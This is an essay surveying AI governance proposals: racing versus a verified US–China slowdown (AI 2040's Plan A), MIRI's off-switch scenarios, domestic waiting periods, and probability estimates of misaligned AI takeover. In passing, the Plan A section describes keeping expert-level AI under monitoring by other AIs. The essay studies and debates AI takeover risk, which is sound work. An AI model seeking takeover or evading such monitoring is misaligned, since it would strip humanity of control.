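In the second ending of AI 2027, the American government pools its companies' computing power to stay ahead of China, and the two countries make a deal only after both have superintelligence. This isn't really steering, because nobody chooses a pace for both countries. AI 2027 therefore compares two ways the leader of a race might behave. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, later graded its forecasts for 2025 and found that AI had advanced about 65% as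 fast as the story assumed. This finding is evidence about the story's dates, but not about which ending is likelier.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed the story with a recommendation, *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040, and contrasts this Plan A with four alternatives.

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, described four possible futures. In the first, governments regulate AI as lightly as they do now. In the second, the United States runs a national project and tries to gain control over AI development everywhere. In the third, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. In the fourth, countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work, and later use it together.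 The researchers judged the risk unacceptable in every future except the fourth. Employees made a request similar to the off switch in their July 2026 statement, but the MIRI researchers want governments to use it.

### Whether a country should try to win

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Existential Risk and Growth* with Trammell, argues that democracies must build superintelligence before dictatorships do because it would bring a decisive military advantage. He also thinks a large lead would make the work safer, because a country two years ahead could spend several months on alignment without losing its lead, while a country two months ahead could not. Later in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first, as Rendall and colleagues report.

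The point about safety fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. In practice, the lead may be too small for that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, estimate that American AI is four to eight months ahead of Chinese AI. The lead would last longer than that if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models. Lifland and colleagues add that American companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their systems. If a country develops AI quickly without protecting its work, its rival could soon be using the same technology.

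The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose the race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing would undermine safety research and make nuclear war more likely, and they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with deterrence, could bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

Their later paper with Rendall describes the danger of war in more detail. A country that is losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Governments might also fear that a rival's AI could find their submarines and mobile missiles, which would make possible the safe first strike that Bostrom describes. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat attempts to find these weapons, but the fear alone could be dangerous in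 a crisis.

Defenders of racing can reply that a dictatorship with superintelligence might rule permanently, an enforced dystopia. Their case is strongest if the rival would race anyway, and much weaker if the situation is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the other accounts' premise that AI will transform the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations were slow to adopt them. They expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to learn how to control it, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

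Narayanan and Kapoor treat races as a problem of particular industries. Competition among social media companies can harm people who have little influence over those companies. But in self-driving cars, Uber and Cruise left the business after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. They therefore prefer ordinary regulation of each industry and defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

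Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Such fast progress doesn't refute the account, because a system can prove theorems long before hospitals and banks reorganise themselves around it. AI research is a harder case for the account, because a company can use a new model in its own laboratory the day training finishes. If using AI for AI research is enough to produce superintelligence, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection.

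### The accounts side by side

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance. The researchers were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the likelihood of several routes to it, including takeover by a superintelligence, takeover by many influence-seeking systems, the slow loss of control that Christiano describes, war, and deliberate misuse. They rated no route much more likely than the others, disagreed widely, and had little confidence in their answers.

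The survey did not compare a race with coordination, but it suggests why the comparison is difficult. If five routes to catastrophe were equally likely, an agreement that completely closed one and did not affect the others would remove only a fifth of the danger.

| Account | What drives the danger | What steering means | Estimated risk | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Haste and fear of China | The leading country slows its own project | No figure | Story |
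| AI 2040 | Haste, concentrated power and war | A verified slowdown by rivals | 75% takeover in a race, 28% with a deal | Story and judgement |
| MIRI researchers, 2025 | Loss of control, misuse, war and tyranny | An off switch, then a halt | Unacceptable without a halt, no figure | Judgement about scenarios |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Accidents and misuse in particular industries | Ordinary regulation and better defences | No figure | Comparison with past technologies |
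| *Against racing to AGI* | Poor safety work and nuclear instability | Cooperation, perhaps with deterrence | Higher in a race, no figure | Philosophical argument |
| Aschenbrenner | A dictatorship winning, or too small a lead | A national project with a large lead | No figure | Strategic argument |
| Gan | The prize and the hazard externality | A common rule | 75% racing, 47% with a year's delay | Game model |
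| Survey, 2021 | Several routes, none far ahead | Not covered | Each route's share of the danger only | Survey |

Only *AI 2040* and Gan give a figure for both arrangements, and their 75% has the same origin.

The accounts also disagree about the alternative to coordination. Aschenbrenner thinks China will lead if America doesn't, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world to adapt reasonably well without strict control. Someone could accept every argument in *AI 2040* about the danger of racing and still oppose a deal because they expect China to break it.

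### How Plan A would work

Plan A begins in 2029, when the United States and China agree to slow down AI development. Neither trusts the other, so the plan relies on controlling computer chips. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide.

In the first year, companies declare which chips they have bought and sold, inspectors check the declarations, and all new training runs stop. Developers can keep serving customers with existing models while both countries install equipment that detects secret training. *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's explanation of the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, says the two countries could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. Part of China's reason to agree is that it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it.

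Under Plan A, research resumes in 2030, and developers publish almost all of it. In Gan's model, publishing everything at once removes the reason to race because nobody can get ahead. In Plan A, publication also lets outsiders see what values a company is training into its AI. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up, so no small group has the exclusive access that a coup would require. The two governments raise a limit on capabilities at the same pace, and each regulates its own companies. Plan A is therefore a common rule that rivals can verify, not a joint project or a world government.

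Under this plan, developers stop in 2035 at AI that matches the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, where AI from other companies and countries monitors them, and use them for alignment research. By 2040, the researchers trust some systems enough to give them important responsibilities, and developers resume work towards superintelligence. The plan is reversible only until this last step.

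A broken deal could be more dangerous than no deal because chips keep accumulating during a slowdown. Kokotajlo said in an interview that a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). To guard against this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's rival can seize or destroy them if the deal collapses. The deal also favours larger training runs over better algorithms, since governments can switch off a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm.

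Alexander thinks the main danger of going too slowly is that the deal would fall apart. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after a little over a decade. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous systems on hardware that inspectors couldn't find. Under Plan A, governments therefore have to solve alignment within about ten years. Kokotajlo thinks they probably can if they carry out the plan very well, but he doesn't expect them to solve it in time.

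### How likely the authors think each plan is

A supplement to the scenario, by its co-author Eli Lifland, estimates the outcome of each plan. Hamamoto reports the figures, which are given here as the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Length is the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over. The last column shows the range among five of the authors.

| Plan | What happens | Length | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
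|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rivals agree on a verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's work and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company slows down alone | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |
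| S | Countries halt frontier AI for years | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given separately |

All five consider Plan D the most likely. They find Plan S attractive and think it might be better than Plan A, but expect it to collapse within about a decade. Alignment researchers would also learn less during that time because they would have only older systems to study.

The chance of a great future is well below the chance of avoiding a takeover. Under Plan A, people keep control with a probability of 72%, but only 42% of futures are great. If no future with a takeover is great, then in 30% of futures people keep control but the result is disappointing. On the same assumption, about 58% of the futures without a takeover are great under Plan A, compared with 40% under Plan D. Most of Plan A's advantage comes from avoiding takeover, but Lifland evidently also expects it to make dystopia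 less likely when people keep control.

Other reports give different numbers. Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of "Plan A (or something like it)" at 5–20%, which may be higher because it includes similar deals. They also report that Kokotajlo cites about a 15% risk of total catastrophe under Plan A. That is lower than Lifland's 28% risk of takeover and the 19–30% range that Hamamoto gives for the individual authors. Perhaps Kokotajlo doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe, or was imagining a better version of the plan. Lifland's estimates also seem to vary, since the scenario puts him at about 50% for Plan C and his supplement implies 60%.

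These differences are small compared with the disagreement among the authors. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover at 90%, and Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, puts it at 45%. Lifland is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D but is not confident in the exact figures, which seems a sensible way to read the table.

### Where the 75% and 40% figures come from

Gan's 75% is based on a worked example in the August 2026 post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. The example illustrates how a regulator might cap the existential risk each company may impose in a month. Independent assessors would study each company's plans and evidence, and the company would have to slow down or add safeguards if the estimated risk was too high.

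To show how the cap might work, they suppose that assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last 1.5 years and carry a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation could lower the risk to about 40% without letting China get ahead. The cap would then allow each of three companies an average risk of roughly 1% a month. They say they are highly uncertain and give the numbers only "for the sake of example".

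The total risk in this example depends on how long development takes. Three companies that each carry a 1% monthly risk for 18 months have a combined risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. But the rule is meant to slow companies down, and if the period grew to 30 months, the same monthly cap would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total near 40%, the regulator would have to lower the cap to just under 0.6%.

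The 75% matches Lifland's estimate for Plan D, so it reflects his own judgement. The 40% is more optimistic than the 55% he gave for domestic regulation in July, probably because the assessors in the example are assumed to do their job well. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

Gan's model uses the 75% as an input, so its results can't confirm that the danger is that large. The model and the source of that figure therefore count as one opinion about the level of risk.

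The group has also become more doubtful about the method. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues on its blog that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them for approval, so they might approve dangerous models. A company with poor security could also have its discoveries stolen, even if it never released a dangerous model. Westover would rather limit AI research directly now and meanwhile develop better ways to measure risk. If these objections are right, a realistic attempt at the rule in the example would probably achieve a smaller drop than the one from 75% to 40%.

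### Combining the numbers

Suppose a race carries a 75% risk and a deal carries a 15% risk, and let q be the chance of a deal. The total risk is

total risk = q × 15% + (1 − q) × 75%

Raising q from 5% to 20% lowers the total from 72% to 63%, a reduction of 9 percentage points. In general, the reduction equals the increase in q multiplied by the difference between the two risks, here 15% × 60 points.

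By this reckoning, even an unlikely deal is worth a great deal of effort. But the answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption, with the chance of a deal rising from 5% to 20% | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|
| Race 75%, deal 15% | 9 points |
| Race 75%, deal 28%, as in Lifland's table | 7 points |
| Deal 28%, replacing domestic regulation at 55% | 4 points |
| Race 75%, deal 15%, and a failed attempt adds 5 points | 5 points |

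The third row matters because the alternative to a deal isn't always a full-speed race. A government willing to negotiate with China would probably also be willing to regulate its own companies. If negotiations failed, it might fall back on Plan C+ instead of Plan D, so a deal would reduce the danger by less.

The reduction in risk also depends on which author's estimate for a race is used. The same increase in the chance of a deal lowers the overall risk by 9 to 11 percentage points with Kokotajlo's estimate of 90%, but by only 2 to 4 with Greenblatt's 45%. Both results use the authors' 19–30% range for the risk under Plan A.

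A deeper problem is that the worlds in which governments agree are not a random sample. People who join gyms live longer partly because healthy people are more likely to join. Similarly, governments might agree only after a frightening accident that also made companies more careful. Even a race might then carry a risk of only 45%. A deal that lowered the risk to 15% would remove 30 percentage points, not 60, so raising the chance of a deal by 15 percentage points would lower the overall risk by 4.5 points.

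Comparing the two conditional risks can also make a deal look less helpful than it is. Governments might agree only when the evidence shows that alignment is very hard, and a race in that same world would be more dangerous than the average race. Campaigners also need to know what would happen if governments agreed only because of their efforts, since such a deal might be weaker than one that governments had wanted all along.

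Failed attempts can also increase the risk. Talks might give a reckless rival time to catch up, or governments might sign a deal and then break it once they have many more chips in storage. The campaign in the first row of the table has a 20% chance of succeeding and an 80% chance of failing. It would do more harm than good if failure added more than 11 percentage points to the risk.

A failed campaign for a deal could also have some benefit, since Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that experience with domestic rules could make a later international agreement work better. Nobody has estimated these effects carefully, so I would use the calculation to see which assumptions matter most, but not to judge how much a campaign for a deal is worth.

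### What a waiting period would achieve

Governments could also slow AI a little without an international deal. Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, proposes American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and companies would have to give outside evaluators the access that Amodei proposed in September. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

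The most novel proposal would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own trial version of the waiting period lasts 14 days.

In Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the delays. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty:

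| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The 14-day estimates assume that the rule applies throughout the takeoff. Delaying one model's first stage of training by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

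Part of the delay comes before AI research is fully automated, so the period between the two milestones, when progress is fastest, would grow by only about 1.5 to 3 months. If each of those months reduced risk as much as a month near full speed does in Gan's model, a 75% risk would fall to about 70%. That is a useful reduction for a fairly simple rule, but the remaining risk is still far above the very small risk that Amodei thinks the right choices could achieve.

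A waiting period could also win support from people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. It slows development most when new models greatly speed up research, which is when the danger is greatest. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and AI improves itself only slowly, the rule will hold back very little.

Stronger domestic rules would provide more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move most of their computing power away from capability research and disclose how they use it, with an auditor verifying the disclosures. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on such research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle of AI improving AI) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and propose using it to set up an international agreement.

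This is the main disagreement with Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and warns against letting authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei's rules might be enough if alignment takes a few more months of careful work, but if it takes a decade, domestic rules can't provide enough time unless China slows down too.

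### Preparing for a race that continues

*AI 2040* describes a race as the most likely future, so people who fear one still have to decide what to do if it continues. In autumn 2026, Alexander's post *Against SURA* criticised the advice to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which would have a worried employee or company quit AI development and warn the public.

Alexander would still prefer a pause that includes every government, and his second choice is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. If both fail, he wants those companies to build powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, spend their lead making it safer, and release it only when a more reckless company is about to overtake them. This is close to Plan C in *AI 2040*. The case for it is that if a careful company quits the race, less careful companies will continue without it.

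Buterin replies that this fallback is effectively the same as the openly nationalistic case for winning. In both, people decide that they are the good side and speed up so that the bad side can't get there first, and every competitor can reason this way. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander answers that he has always put win-win bargaining first, and accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

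The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a more direct moral objection in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He argues that a person helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks that employees who resign and explain why do influence others, and that a careful company's own progress shortens the time left before dangerous AI arrives. But he notes that he and Alexander both support a global pause, so they differ less in practice than it may seem.

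Lifland's estimates give a rough idea of when a careful company would reduce risk by quitting the AI race. If the company stays, leads the race and spends its lead on safety, the risk is 60%. If it quits and the others race on, the risk is 75%, but quitting might help bring about a deal, under which the risk is 28%. If a deal were impossible while the company stayed, quitting would have to create a 32% chance of one to be the better choice. That threshold falls to 16% if the company would hold a lead and spend it on safety only half the time. Both thresholds would be higher if a deal could also happen with the company still racing.

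The AI Futures Project expects neither condition to hold. It doubts that the winner of a race will have much of a lead or would slow down alone to reduce the danger. This weakens the case for the fallback, even if a careful winner would be better than a reckless one.

Irving objects that Alexander argues against an unusually weak version of stopping. Irving prefers a temporary pause, whose main risk would be the ground the company lost while waiting. That risk is much smaller than the risk of leaving the race to others for good, so a short pause could be worth trying even if it had much less than a 16% chance of leading to a deal.
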